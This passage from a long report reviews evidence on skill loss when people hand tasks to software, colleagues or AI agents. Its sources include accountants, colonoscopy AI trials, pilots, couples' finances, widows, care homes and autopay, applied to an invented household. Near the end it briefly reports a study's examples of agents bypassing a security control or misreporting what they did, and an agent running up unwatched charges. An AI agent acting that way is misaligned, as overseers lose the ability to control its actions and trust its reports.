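They had also lost track of what the job involved. The old program had been allocating the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, and after the switch nobody did this because nobody knew it was necessary. The accountants could request features for the new system, but they didn't request this one because they had never noticed it. According to one of them, the people planning the new system had dismissed the allocation function as a "luxury feature", and a year went by before anyone realised what was missing. The tax office and clients started asking why balance sheets didn't match, and one client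 asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

The couple could miss a step in the same way. Suppose their agent has been sending the electricity supplier a monthly meter reading. Either parent could read the meter, but if they don't know the supplier expects a reading, they will get estimated bills and may not find out why for a long time.

### Why nobody had noticed

The program worked for seven years, and neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports, so nothing prompted the accountants to check whether they still understood the reports. One told the researchers she had had "no worries whatsoever". The program could show how it had calculated any figure, but the accountants rarely looked. They also stopped paying attention in training sessions about changes to tax law, since the next update would cover the changes. When the tax office sent a query, one accountant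 pasted the program's suggested answer into the reply.

Macnamara and colleagues expected people who keep doing a task with AI help to be less aware of their decline than people who give it up. The accountants were in between. They did little of the work, but they still submitted the reports and were legally responsible for them, which may have made them feel they were still doing the job. Approving an agent's proposals could have the same effect on the couple.

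The managers had given the risk some thought and made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But external courses were optional for everyone else, and nobody tested what they knew. The designated expert disliked the decision to remove the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining knowledge with them. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, learned how bad things were when she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was told they came from the program's report.

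Workers may now be more aware of the risk. In a survey of US health-care workers cited by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### How the firm recovered, and how long it took

The firm first paid consultants from the company that had sold the old program, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. Meanwhile the accountants opened old client records in an offline copy of the program and worked backwards from its figures to learn how it had calculated them. They read the manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and solved example cases together in workshops. Managers sent them on courses, this time compulsory, and had them write instructions for future use.

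The accountants were still struggling when the researchers first visited in November 2016. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm removed the program, their skills were clearly improving. The relearning took less time than that, because it only began in earnest after the errors were discovered. Nobody measured when, or whether, the accountants regained their earlier level of skill.

The couple's paperwork is far simpler than Finnish depreciation rules, so they should need less time than the accountants did. But they have no employer to pay for consultants or compulsory courses, and they may not have saved the agent's records, whereas the firm's old records had survived. When the accountants asked for the automatic functions back, their managers at first refused because they wanted staff to have the knowledge themselves. The couple would be free to sign up for another agent.

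### What one firm can and cannot show

The case is weaker evidence of skill decay than it first appears. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and at least one of them had never done the work without the program, so she had no skill to lose, though a colleague with long experience of fixed assets did. The researchers didn't test either of them and relied on what people remembered. Tax rules also change every year, so some of the knowledge the accountants lacked was new rather than forgotten.

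The study also had no comparison group. Accountants who had always calculated depreciation by hand might also have made mistakes after moving to an unfamiliar system. Other research on accounting is mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who had long used computerised decision aids knew less about their subject, and one in which company-wide management software caused no such loss.

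Cases like this also come to notice because something went wrong. The team found the problem by chance while studying accounting automation in general, and made it the subject of a study only because the accountants were struggling. They would have had nothing to investigate at a firm that switched off similar software without trouble. Similarly, much of the concern about pilots' skills comes from crash investigations. The accounting case therefore shows that experienced people can lose skill at a delegated task without realising it, but not how often this happens.

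### Doctors who had AI on some days

The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), has far more data. It covers 1,443 examinations done without AI, before and after four Polish clinics introduced a detection tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the tool's introduction and 22.4% after, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

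Secondary accounts differ on how the doctors came to work without AI in the second period. According to the paper, the clinics were taking part in a trial that assigned AI by date, and the equipment switched on or off automatically. Doctors therefore couldn't save the AI for difficult patients, which would have distorted the comparison. They also didn't lose it permanently, since a doctor who worked without it one day might have it back the next.

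A change in the patients is a serious alternative explanation for the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations that qualified for the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, and they didn't know why more than a third of patients were examined. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether anyone was rushing. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since the additional examinations partly replaced screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season could have made a difference.

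The results on days with AI also make it plausible that the two periods had different kinds of patients. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen.

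The fall was uneven too. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of it. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they started high, which often happens when an unusually good period ends. That can't be the whole explanation, because rates at the clinics that started low should then have risen, and they fell slightly as well. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any adenomas they missed were probably the less dangerous kind.

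Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In the paper, the team suggests that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but used it less.

### A trial that removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI detection tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp is.

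| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors did no worse after losing the AI than before they had it. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error puts the true final rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The AI had not helped these doctors, which suggests they never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors did benefit while they had it, but they were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

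Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary. When the Polish doctors worked unassisted, they still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had several months to readjust. Temporary harm would fit the brief dip described earlier.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. These doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI, yet their detection rate without it didn't decline. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so this study isn't conclusive either. Still, two of the three studies found no loss, and the Polish result now looks more like a product of unusual circumstances than a general rule.

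Unlike the couple, the doctors kept doing the task themselves, guiding the instrument and looking at the screen in every examination even when they had AI. Their experience is a reasonable guide for a family that reads each of the agent's proposals carefully, but it doesn't show what happens when people stop doing a task altogether.

### Which parts of a job fade first

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was. Others struggled to decide which navigational step came next or to recognise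 that an instrument had failed.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so some may never have been good at the tasks they found hard. Pilots still fly by hand around take-off and landing, which gives them some practice at handling the aircraft but little at navigating without a map. Their attention during automated flight also seems to have mattered, as those whose minds wandered more tended to do worse on the thinking tasks.

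The accountants' difficulties were similar. They could use a spreadsheet and enter figures, but they didn't know which step was due or notice when one was missing. Bainbridge worried that plant operators would lose both their manual skill and their understanding of what the plant was doing. The evidence from pilots and accountants suggests that the second loss is the greater danger.

Household administration has almost no equivalent of handling the aircraft. The closest is routine work such as filling in a form or making a bank transfer, which the parent would probably manage on the first day. Keeping track of what is due, deciding what to do next and spotting a wrong charge are more like the tasks that gave the pilots trouble. They are also the easiest to leave to an agent, because nobody sees them being done. A parent who tested their skills by paying one bill by hand could easily conclude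 that they had lost nothing.

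## When a partner or carer takes over daily tasks

Many people have long left the household paperwork to a husband or wife, and some have relied on a carer for washing and dressing. They are the nearest long-run precedent for people who use a personal agent. The Finnish accountants relied on their software for seven years, but one partner in a marriage may manage the money for forty. The work is much the same as an agent's, and whoever takes it on usually does all of it, including noticing that a payment is due. The arrangement often ends without warning or consent, when the partner who does the work dies or leaves.

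Someone who lives with the person doing the paperwork has more chances to learn about it than someone who uses an agent. A spouse may complain about the new insurer over dinner or leave the contract on the kitchen table.

In the invented household, one parent had left the paperwork to their spouse for ten years before the agent started, so by the time the agent stops, that parent hasn't done the paperwork for thirteen years.

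### How one partner comes to run the money

In *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, Ward and Lynch (2019) reported a series of studies of couples and money, aiming to explain why many adults know so little about personal finance and why courses on it rarely help. They suspected that many people know little because their partner handles the finances.

Ward and Lynch's third study, a survey of people in new relationships, found that financial knowledge didn't determine which partner managed the money. If the more knowledgeable partner had usually taken the job, a later gap between the two would be no surprise. Instead, it tended to go to whoever was doing less of the other shared work, such as laundry or gardening. In *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, Ward says it went to the partner "who hated it the least".

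Tharp, a finance academic who discussed the research on the financial planning site Kitces.com, thinks economists should have expected this. A company's finance chief may know far more about money than a spouse who stays at home, but the couple can still be better off if the spouse pays the bills and the finance chief focuses on work. Tharp also lists some factors that were associated with handling the household's finances, including age, gender, wanting to do it, and confidence in finding financial information. So partners who start with equal knowledge may still differ in how fast they would have learned.

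### A gap that widens with the years

In their first study, Ward and Lynch asked people in long-term relationships how long they had been together and how much of the financial responsibility was theirs, then gave them a 13-question test of financial knowledge. The study had about 275 participants, according to the website Next Avenue. People in longer relationships scored higher if they had a lot of the responsibility, but not if they had little. Tharp describes a slight upward trend for both partners when couples shared the responsibility equally.

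The same pattern could also appear if couples swap roles when one partner turns out to know more, or if couples who stay together for decades differ from those who separate. Ward and Lynch examined both possibilities in their second study and concluded that neither explained the gap.

The study tested each person only once, though, so it didn't measure whether anyone's knowledge changed. Tharp adds that people who take on all of the finances probably differ from people who take on none in ways that are hard to adjust for. For example, people who enjoy reading about money could take on the job and also learn more every year, even if they learned nothing from doing it.

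The fourth study deals with this objection better, because it was an experiment. Ward and Lynch gave people in new couples false feedback about how much their partner knew about health and about money. People who believed their partner knew a lot about health but little about money learned and remembered more new financial information, even if they felt unsure of themselves on the subject. Because the researchers had made up the feedback, the difference probably came from what people believed about their partner, not from a lifelong interest in money.

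An agent that handles bills, insurance and medical appointments is like a partner who is good at everything. If people respond to it as they did to the feedback, its users will pay less attention to all three subjects. In most couples, by contrast, each partner still looks after some areas. *Aging and Strategic Learning* (Hsu, 2011) cites surveys in which 60–80% of American women were the main decision-makers about their family's health care, while men more often ran the finances.

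### Choosing badly and not reading

In the last two studies, partners separately made financial decisions, such as choosing a car loan or a medium-term investment fund. Those with less responsibility at home made worse choices, even though they could read expert information first. According to the McCombs article, the people who had delegated the most for the longest were the least likely to read that information.

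Having time to look things up is therefore less of an advantage for a household than it seemed, since some people won't use that time. The finding also does not fit well with the idea that people learn what they need to know. In an abstract for a 2017 seminar, Lynch noted that financial education does little to change people's behaviour unless it comes just before a decision. These participants had information at that point, but those who most needed it ignored it.

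One reason may be that they still had a partner. Someone who makes a choice in a study can leave the real loan to a spouse, but a widow can't. Another may be that financial information is harder to understand for readers who don't know the terms, so they put in more effort and learn less from each page. Only the second reason would still apply after an agent stopped for good, and it would affect a parent who had never done the paperwork more than one who had.

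### Forgetting or never learning

It is unclear whether the partners who had delegated knew less than before. The abstract of Ward and Lynch's paper says only that low responsibility was not associated with increases in knowledge. *Having a 'household chief financial officer' can ruin financial literacy*, from Lynch's university, CU Boulder, goes further, saying that these partners "actually decline". The McCombs article says that some may. The trade magazine Financial Planning reports the decline among people with no responsibility at all, and Tharp interprets it as skill that deteriorated without use.

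These accounts are compatible if people with a small share of the work held steady while people with none fell behind. But a lower average among those who had delegated for longer wouldn't show that anyone forgot anything. Suppose people with no responsibility score 8 out of 13 after two years together, and others like them score 7 after thirty years. The second group may have got worse, or they may already have scored 7 when the relationship began.

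There is better evidence that people fail to learn tasks their partner handles than that they forget them. Partners begin at about the same level, the one responsible for the task improves, and the experiment with false feedback shows that relying on a partner reduces learning. The second parent has therefore probably lost more over the thirteen years by not learning than by forgetting, and much of the work will be new to that parent. The first parent has no close counterpart in this research. The right comparison would be people who ran the finances for years and then passed them to a spouse.

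When one partner delegates to the other, someone at home still knows how things work. Tharp points out that people who did all of their household's finances scored highest on the test, so a couple who specialise may make better decisions than a couple who share, as long as they stay together. When a couple delegate to an agent, neither gains that expertise. The first parent could have taught the second parent and the daughter, but may be a less reliable teacher after three years without practice.

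### When it pays to learn someone else's job

Ward and Lynch describe delegation as a hidden risk. Hsu, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, argues that people can sensibly put off learning what their partner knows, provided they start in time.

Hsu's model concerns a wife whose husband manages the money and who will outlive him. While he is alive, she gets no use from financial knowledge of her own. If she learns early, she waits years for the benefit, and some of what she learned will be forgotten or out of date by then. If she leaves it until he dies, she has to learn at the moment she needs the knowledge. Let D be the time of his death and T the time of hers. Before he dies, the value to her at time t of learning a little more is:

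value = [β(1 − δ)]^(D − t) × B

Here β is the discount factor, which measures how much she values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit today. The depreciation rate, δ, is the share of the knowledge that she loses each year. B is the total benefit she will get as a widow:

B = v′(K) × (1 + β + β² + … + β^(T − D))

v′(K) is the yearly benefit of knowing a little more when she already knows K. Hsu uses 0.97 for β and 0.03 for δ, so the expression in square brackets is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. Each year of waiting therefore reduces the value of what she learns by about 6%.

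| When she learns | Value compared with learning it when needed |
|---|---|
| 20 years early | 30% |
| 10 years early | 54% |
| 5 years early | 74% |
| 1 year early | 94% |

Learning also takes time she could spend on other things, and she gives up more with each further hour. The model therefore predicts that she will learn slowly at first, speed up as widowhood approaches, and stop once she is a widow, because she then has fewer and fewer years left to use anything new. It also predicts that women who expect a longer widowhood will learn more. That effect should be weaker, since for the couples Hsu studied, being a year closer to widowhood matters about 1.7 times as much on average as expecting an extra year of it.

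What is worth learning early depends heavily on how fast the knowledge goes out of date. General knowledge, such as how an insurance excess works, may lose only 3% of its value a year. Knowledge of current arrangements loses value much faster. If 30% of what the couple know about their contracts becomes useless each year (an invented figure), learning it five years early is worth only 14% as much as learning it when needed. It would make sense for the couple to keep up their understanding of insurance but rely on records for the details of each policy.

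The model assumes that the wife knows when her husband will die, but Hsu notes that the predictions still hold if she knows only the odds. Her incentive to learn grows because the odds of his death rise with age. The chance that a company closes its agent, however, may be no higher in the fifth year than in the first. If it is 10% every year, then under Hsu's values, knowledge gained in any year is worth about 61% as much as knowledge gained when it is needed. Couples who decide in the first year that learning isn't worth the trouble would have no more reason to start later, so they would be unprepared when the agent stopped.

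### Wives who learn before they are widowed

Hsu tested the predictions on 224 American couples from a 2008 survey. The women were 60.5 years old on average and their husbands about two and a half years older. Both partners judged whether 24 statements about topics such as compound interest, inflation and the stock market were true or false, and rated how sure they were. Hsu then used life tables to estimate how long each woman had before widowhood (15 years on average) and how long she would live as a widow (13 years on average).

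The women scored 0.37 standard deviations below their husbands on average. The gap was about 0.04 standard deviations smaller for each year closer to widowhood. At that rate, an average gap would close in roughly nine years, and about 80% of the women would catch up with their husbands before the expected start of widowhood. The expected length of widowhood had no significant effect.

The gap could also narrow because husbands get worse, but the result remained after Hsu adjusted for both partners' scores on tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed, which tend to fall with age. The result was also stronger among women who weren't the household's main financial expert and absent among those who were, as we would expect if wives were catching up on work they would have to take over. But only 16% of the wives, about 36 women, were the main expert, so that comparison is weak.

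A larger problem is that the survey was a single cross-section, so Hsu could only compare women with older husbands to women with younger ones, not observe whether any of the 224 learned over time. The estimates of time to widowhood depended on age, sex and race, so anything else that changes with age could produce the same pattern. Retirement is an obvious candidate, because it brings decisions about pensions and savings and more time to discuss them. Hsu argues that generational differences would, if anything, hide the effect, since younger women married later and faced a higher risk of divorce, which gave them reasons to learn about money early.

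Hsu therefore checked a second survey that questioned the same married women repeatedly between 2002 and 2010. As widowhood came closer, the women were more likely to follow the stock market, to offer an opinion on whether shares would rise, and to be right. These are loose measures of financial knowledge, and retirement could also affect them, but they do track changes in the same people.

A woman can catch up with her husband and still know little if he knows little himself. She could also answer all 24 questions correctly without knowing which bank holds the savings.

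Even people who expect a handover often delay it. Hsu describes research with Robert Willis on couples in which the partner who handled the money was losing mental abilities. The other partner eventually took over, but often well after money problems had begun. Couples who had to manage their own retirement accounts switched much earlier than couples whose retirement income arrived automatically. Households may be just as slow to replace an agent whose work is getting worse, particularly if the mistakes are small and nobody is looking for them.

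### Taking over after a death

For *The business of death*, DiGiacomo, Lewis and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 Australian widows three times each over a year. On average, the women were 71 and had been married for 43 years. Several named taking over the household finances as the hardest part of coping with their husband's death.

Much of what they described had little to do with financial skill. They had to send death certificates to banks, councils and electricity companies, move accounts and property into their own name, and settle the estate. One woman, called Katherine in the paper, had a joint account with her husband as the main holder. The bank put her through a complicated process, blamed her for the delays and charged her extra fees. She found it demoralising even with a solicitor's help. Others were upset each time they had to remove their husband's name from an account.

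An agent's users would avoid most of this, because the accounts are in their own names and they haven't lost a partner. But like survivors, they would have gaps in their knowledge of current arrangements. AARP's *Open Up Your Marriage (the Money Part, That Is)* lists questions that a survivor may be unable to answer, such as which bills are due and when, where the investments are, and how to get into the accounts. It also reports that one in seven married Americans don't know how much debt their spouse has.

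The interviews also suggest that advance warning isn't enough to make people learn the tasks. About three-quarters of the women had cared for a sick husband for at least three months before he died, for an average of 3.3 years. Hsu's model predicts that they would have used the time to learn. Some may have, but looking after a dying man leaves little energy for reading about pensions, and asking him where the papers are means talking about his death. When a company announces that it will discontinue an agent, users face neither difficulty.

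The women talked about money and paperwork most in the first round of interviews. That could mean they coped better as the months passed, but the later interviews were also shorter. The researchers thought some widows might need help for years.

Grief makes it hard to tell how much of the women's trouble came from losing the division of labour, because mourning can make even familiar forms difficult. The women had also grown up when many families expected husbands to manage the money, and almost half had not finished secondary school. Some had probably never had the chance to learn the work they were taking over. DiGiacomo and colleagues recruited partly through health and social services and hospital memorial events, which may have attracted women who needed support. The interviews are too pessimistic a guide for the first parent, who has ten years of experience and is not bereaved. They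 apply better to the second parent, who also has to learn the work from scratch.

### Help that leaves people less able

Partners mostly take over tasks because it is convenient, whereas carers do so because someone seems unable to manage. If the carer misjudges this, the help might make the person less able. Avorn and Langer tested that idea in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982). They randomly assigned 72 care-home residents to three groups. One group got extensive help with a puzzle, another got only encouragement, and a control group got neither. The group that got help did worse than both of the others.

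Missed practice explains the first difference, since people who watch somebody else place the pieces learn less than people who place them. It doesn't explain the second, because the controls had no coaching. Something about the help seems to have held people back, perhaps because they concluded that the puzzle was too hard for them or got used to waiting for the helper. Either would be a loss of confidence or effort rather than skill, much like the reluctance to keep trying that Liu and colleagues saw in people who had just lost access to an AI.

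The trial was small, with about 24 people in each group if the groups were equal, and the residents were old and dependent on staff. A resident whose carer takes over a puzzle may well think the carer doubts their ability, but people are unlikely to feel judged when a software agent pays their water bill, since it would do the same for an accountant. They could still come to think that paperwork needs an expert, especially if they have seen how quickly the agent does it.

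In dementia care, researchers call the difference between what people could do and what they actually do "excess disability". According to *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, it arises when other people expect too little of someone with dementia and so give that person fewer chances to use the abilities they still have.

*Excess disability during morning care in nursing home residents with dementia* (Rogers and colleagues, 2000) compared two ways of helping 17 residents with tasks such as dressing. Under usual care, the staff's help tended to keep residents dependent. Under the alternative, staff gave residents more opportunities to do things themselves and replaced physical help with spoken prompts. The residents became more independent and no more disruptive. Because the same people did better under different care, their illness could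 not explain all of their dependence.

Some residents have responded to this approach within days, which is too fast for severely impaired people to have relearned how to dress. They probably still had the ability but no occasion to use it in their care routine. This is the most encouraging interpretation of any loss that follows delegation, because the remedy is to help less. But it may not apply to tasks like contesting an electricity bill. People dress every day for decades before they need a carer, while few have had nearly as much practice at contesting bills, which can also require knowing what changed in the last year.

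The alternative approach also took longer than usual care, which helps to explain why carers take over. Prompting somebody to button a shirt is slower than buttoning it for them. The same trade-off applies at home, where an agent can renew a policy in minutes, while talking a teenager through the renewal could take an evening.

On the other side, an older study by Kelman, *An Experiment in the Rehabilitation of Nursing Home Patients*, reported that disabled people on public assistance in New York nursing homes had an "extremely limited potential" for improvement in self-care. More chances to use an ability won't bring it back when illness has removed it.

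### Training people to resume daily tasks

Some health and social services try to reverse dependence through reablement, the nearest thing to a tested programme for taking back control. A team visits an older person at home, usually for six to twelve weeks, and helps them relearn everyday tasks, working towards goals the person has chosen.

Reviews of reablement reach different conclusions. Buma, Vluggen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness and Common Features of Reablement Services on Clients’ Daily Functioning*, found 19 studies with 6,534 people, ten of which reported better daily functioning. A count like this doesn't reveal how large the improvements were. Three other reviews combined the results of separate trials:

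- Cochrane, Furlong and colleagues (2016), in *Time-limited home-care reablement services*, found two trials of reablement at home, in Australia and Norway.
- Rahja, Laver and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of reablement interventions*, looked at programmes inside care homes.
- Högstedt, Grooten and colleagues (2026), in *The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living*, covered 27 trials of home rehabilitation more broadly. Only three tested reablement, while 11 tested "activity-based" programmes, in which therapists had people practise everyday tasks.

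The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. Positive numbers mean people in the programme did better than those who received usual care or no programme.

| Review and outcome | Evidence | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane and colleagues, everyday function after reablement at home | 2 trials, 249 people | 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.53 |
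| Rahja and colleagues, everyday function after reablement in care homes | 5 studies | 0.17 | −0.25 to 0.59 |
| Högstedt and colleagues, basic self-care after activity-based programmes | 1,048 people | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Högstedt and colleagues, complex daily tasks after activity-based programmes | 603 people | −0.15 | −0.31 to 0.01 |

Both reablement results in the table are very uncertain. Cochrane and colleagues and Rahja and colleagues rated their evidence as very low quality, the lowest grade on the usual scale. Högstedt and colleagues also found no significant effect of reablement on the tasks participants had chosen to work on, and rated that evidence as low to very low quality. The evidence for improvement in basic self-care after activity-based programmes is more trustworthy, with a rating of moderate.

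The last row of the table is the most relevant to household administration. Practice with a therapist helped people with basic self-care, such as washing and dressing, but had no clear effect on complex tasks such as shopping and preparing meals, which require planning and keeping track of things. The pilots in the Boeing simulator showed a similar split between handling the aircraft and thinking ahead.

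The participants in Högstedt and colleagues' trials had poor physical performance or trouble with daily tasks, and their average age ranged from 74 to 87. Someone with weak legs may know how to shop but be unable to carry the bags home. The participants' abilities had usually declined through age or illness before they received help, so a programme's failure to restore those abilities isn't evidence that the help caused the decline. Healthy middle-aged parents could still do the work when they handed it over, and the only obstacles to resuming it are disuse and three years of changes.

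## Automatic payments and the first users of personal agents

Illness and grief complicate the evidence from care homes and widows. Automatic bill payment is easier to interpret, because many healthy people have chosen it for convenience and kept it for years. It delegates much less than a personal agent does, since a direct debit pays whatever the supplier charges and never looks for a better deal. But it also removes a monthly reason to look at the bill. Utilities have records of how much their customers used before and after they signed up.

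### Electricity bills that customers stop reading

*Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (Sexton, 2015) studied customers of Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. The billing records ran from 1994 to 2010 and included more than 14 million monthly entries for homes and 3 million for businesses, according to Duke University's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015). Sexton compared the change in electricity use among customers who enrolled in automatic payment with the change among those who didn't. Enrolment raised use by 4.0% in homes and by up to 8.1% in businesses.

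Sexton's explanation is that customers who no longer have to open the bill lose track of what electricity costs them and use it more freely. If so, they have lost knowledge of their current arrangements but kept their skills. They can still read a bill and turn down the air conditioning, but they don't know that this month's total is high, so they have no reason to do either. Sexton proposed a correspondingly small remedy, which would require customers to open an email, text message or web page at least once a month before the payment went through.

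Billing records don't show whether anyone read a bill, so the explanation that customers stopped reading them is an inference. Customers also chose when to enrol. A couple with a new baby might sign up because they are busy and use more electricity because they are home all day, and comparing them with other customers doesn't separate the effect of the baby from the effect of automatic payment.

### Water customers who went back to paying by hand

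*The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation* (Lott, 2017) reports a similar analysis for a water utility in Reno, Nevada, using records from 2003 to 2017. The table gives the main estimates from a sample that excluded customers with less than a year of bills before they enrolled.

| Situation | Estimated change in water use |
|---|---|
| On automatic payment, all year | +2.3% |
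| On automatic payment, May to September | +3.2% |
| On automatic payment during a drought appeal | a further +6.0% |
| After leaving automatic payment | −1.8% |

The increase took three or four years to appear. A new baby or a pay rise would probably have had a faster effect, so the delay fits Lott's view that people gradually lost track of how much they used. The increase was also similar in cheap and expensive homes, which is some evidence that rising incomes didn't cause it.

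In the summers of 2014 and 2015, the utility asked everyone to use 10% less water than in 2013. Customers on automatic payment responded much less than the others. They may have missed the request because they weren't reading what the utility sent them, or people who choose automatic payment may be less willing to let their lawns go brown. A household with an agent could miss other notices that companies send with a bill, such as a change in contract terms.

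The customers who left automatic payment are the most interesting group here because they took a delegated task back. Their water use fell by most of the amount it had risen, which is what we would expect if seeing the bill again was enough to restore their attention. But only about 2% of accounts left, and the estimated drop was only weakly significant. Lott adds that changes in income could also explain the pattern. People short of money might both cancel automatic payments and save water.

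An agent that monitors bills should be better than a direct debit at catching a sudden jump, but it may not warn anyone about a 2% rise spread over four years. On a $100 monthly bill, that is $2 a month, which many people would happily pay to avoid the paperwork.

### Card payments that are on time but too small

British credit card holders can set up an automatic monthly payment of the full balance, a fixed sum or only the required minimum. *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) followed cards for up to 23 months and compared those that switched to automatic minimum payments with similar cards that didn't. Missed payments almost disappeared after the switch, but total repayments fell by about 40% because people stopped making occasional larger payments by hand. The researchers estimate that these cardholders could have saved about a fifth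 of their interest and fees by not switching. People rarely went back to manual payment.

An experiment casts doubt on how much of this is due to inattention. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*, studied 40,708 people with new cards and hid the automatic minimum option from one group. Only 9.6% of that group initially signed up for automatic minimum payments, compared with 36.9% of the others, yet six months later their debts were not significantly lower. Many had picked a fixed sum barely above the minimum. A shortage of cash may explain this. Bank records for some of the cardholders show that half of them had practically run out of available cash at some point in the three months before they opened the card. Inattention probably isn't the main reason these people stayed in debt, though it may still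 play a part, since the experiment mainly changed how much people paid automatically and did little to make them look at their statements.

Card data also suggest that paying on time is not much of a skill to lose. Late fees fall sharply in the first few months after people get a card. *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) found that the whole decline came from people who set up automatic payments after paying late. Those who carried on paying by hand did not learn to remember, even after months of practice. They were as likely as ever to incur another fee, even though they had the money.

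Wang (2024), in *To Pay or Autopay?*, estimates that automatic payment raised the chance of making the minimum payment by 20 to 29 percentage points at one card company, more than doubling it. If cardholders like these lost automatic payment, many would immediately start missing bills. That would look like skill decay, but they would only be missing bills as often as they did before they enrolled.

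### What people give to agents

There is much less data on personal agents, and most of it concerns software developers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study of an AI model marketplace in which programming made up 58% of agent work by amount of text processed.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 what they used agents for. Of these users, 84% reported building software features, 55% administrative tasks, and 53% planning and organisation. Three-quarters of them worked in software engineering or research, and the administrative tasks may have included office paperwork. The team also looked for Reddit communities about using agents for administration, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and were mostly inactive.

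*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites earlier findings that people rely on AI more for objective tasks than for subjective or personally important ones. If that holds for agents, the couple would hand over the water bill more readily than the choice of a doctor, and would stay in practice at choosing doctors.

### How closely they check

People tend to be cautious about agents at first. Participants in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), who were helping to design agents for household energy, all initially wanted one that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some expected to allow it more independence once it had earned their trust. One was happy to let AI find the best deal because "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs". Delegation can't erode this participant's ability to compare tariffs, because they don't have it, but they won't learn to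 compare them either.

Users of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, seem to have quickly stopped requiring it to ask permission. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 in which people described using it. Many of the people who liked its independence kept extending its access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. People were usually satisfied when they wrote about what the agent had delivered, and mostly dissatisfied when they wrote about supervising it. Like the electricity customers, one user had been paying for something without watching it, and discovered that the agent had been running up charges by checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled.

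The posts also offer some evidence about whether people are willing to take work back. After repeated failures, people typically changed the underlying AI model, moved the agent to another computer or gave it easier jobs. They seldom went back to doing everything themselves. This pattern comes from a close reading of 240 excerpts, and people who gave up on OpenClaw may have stopped posting about it. Ma and colleagues also didn't follow individual users over time, so the posts can't show how anyone's habits changed.

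dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more often let it work without approval, but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. This is a sensible way to supervise, but it depends on recognising what is unusual. A programmer who reads code all day can do that more easily than a parent who hasn't seen an insurance quote for three years.

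Some failures are also hard to notice. Mittal and colleagues showed participants written descriptions of 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent that bypasses a security control or misreports what it did. Participants tended to expect the kinds they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. The study did not test whether they would have caught the failures.

### Three anecdotes

First-hand accounts give a better idea of daily use, although three people who chose to talk about their agents can't represent everyone.

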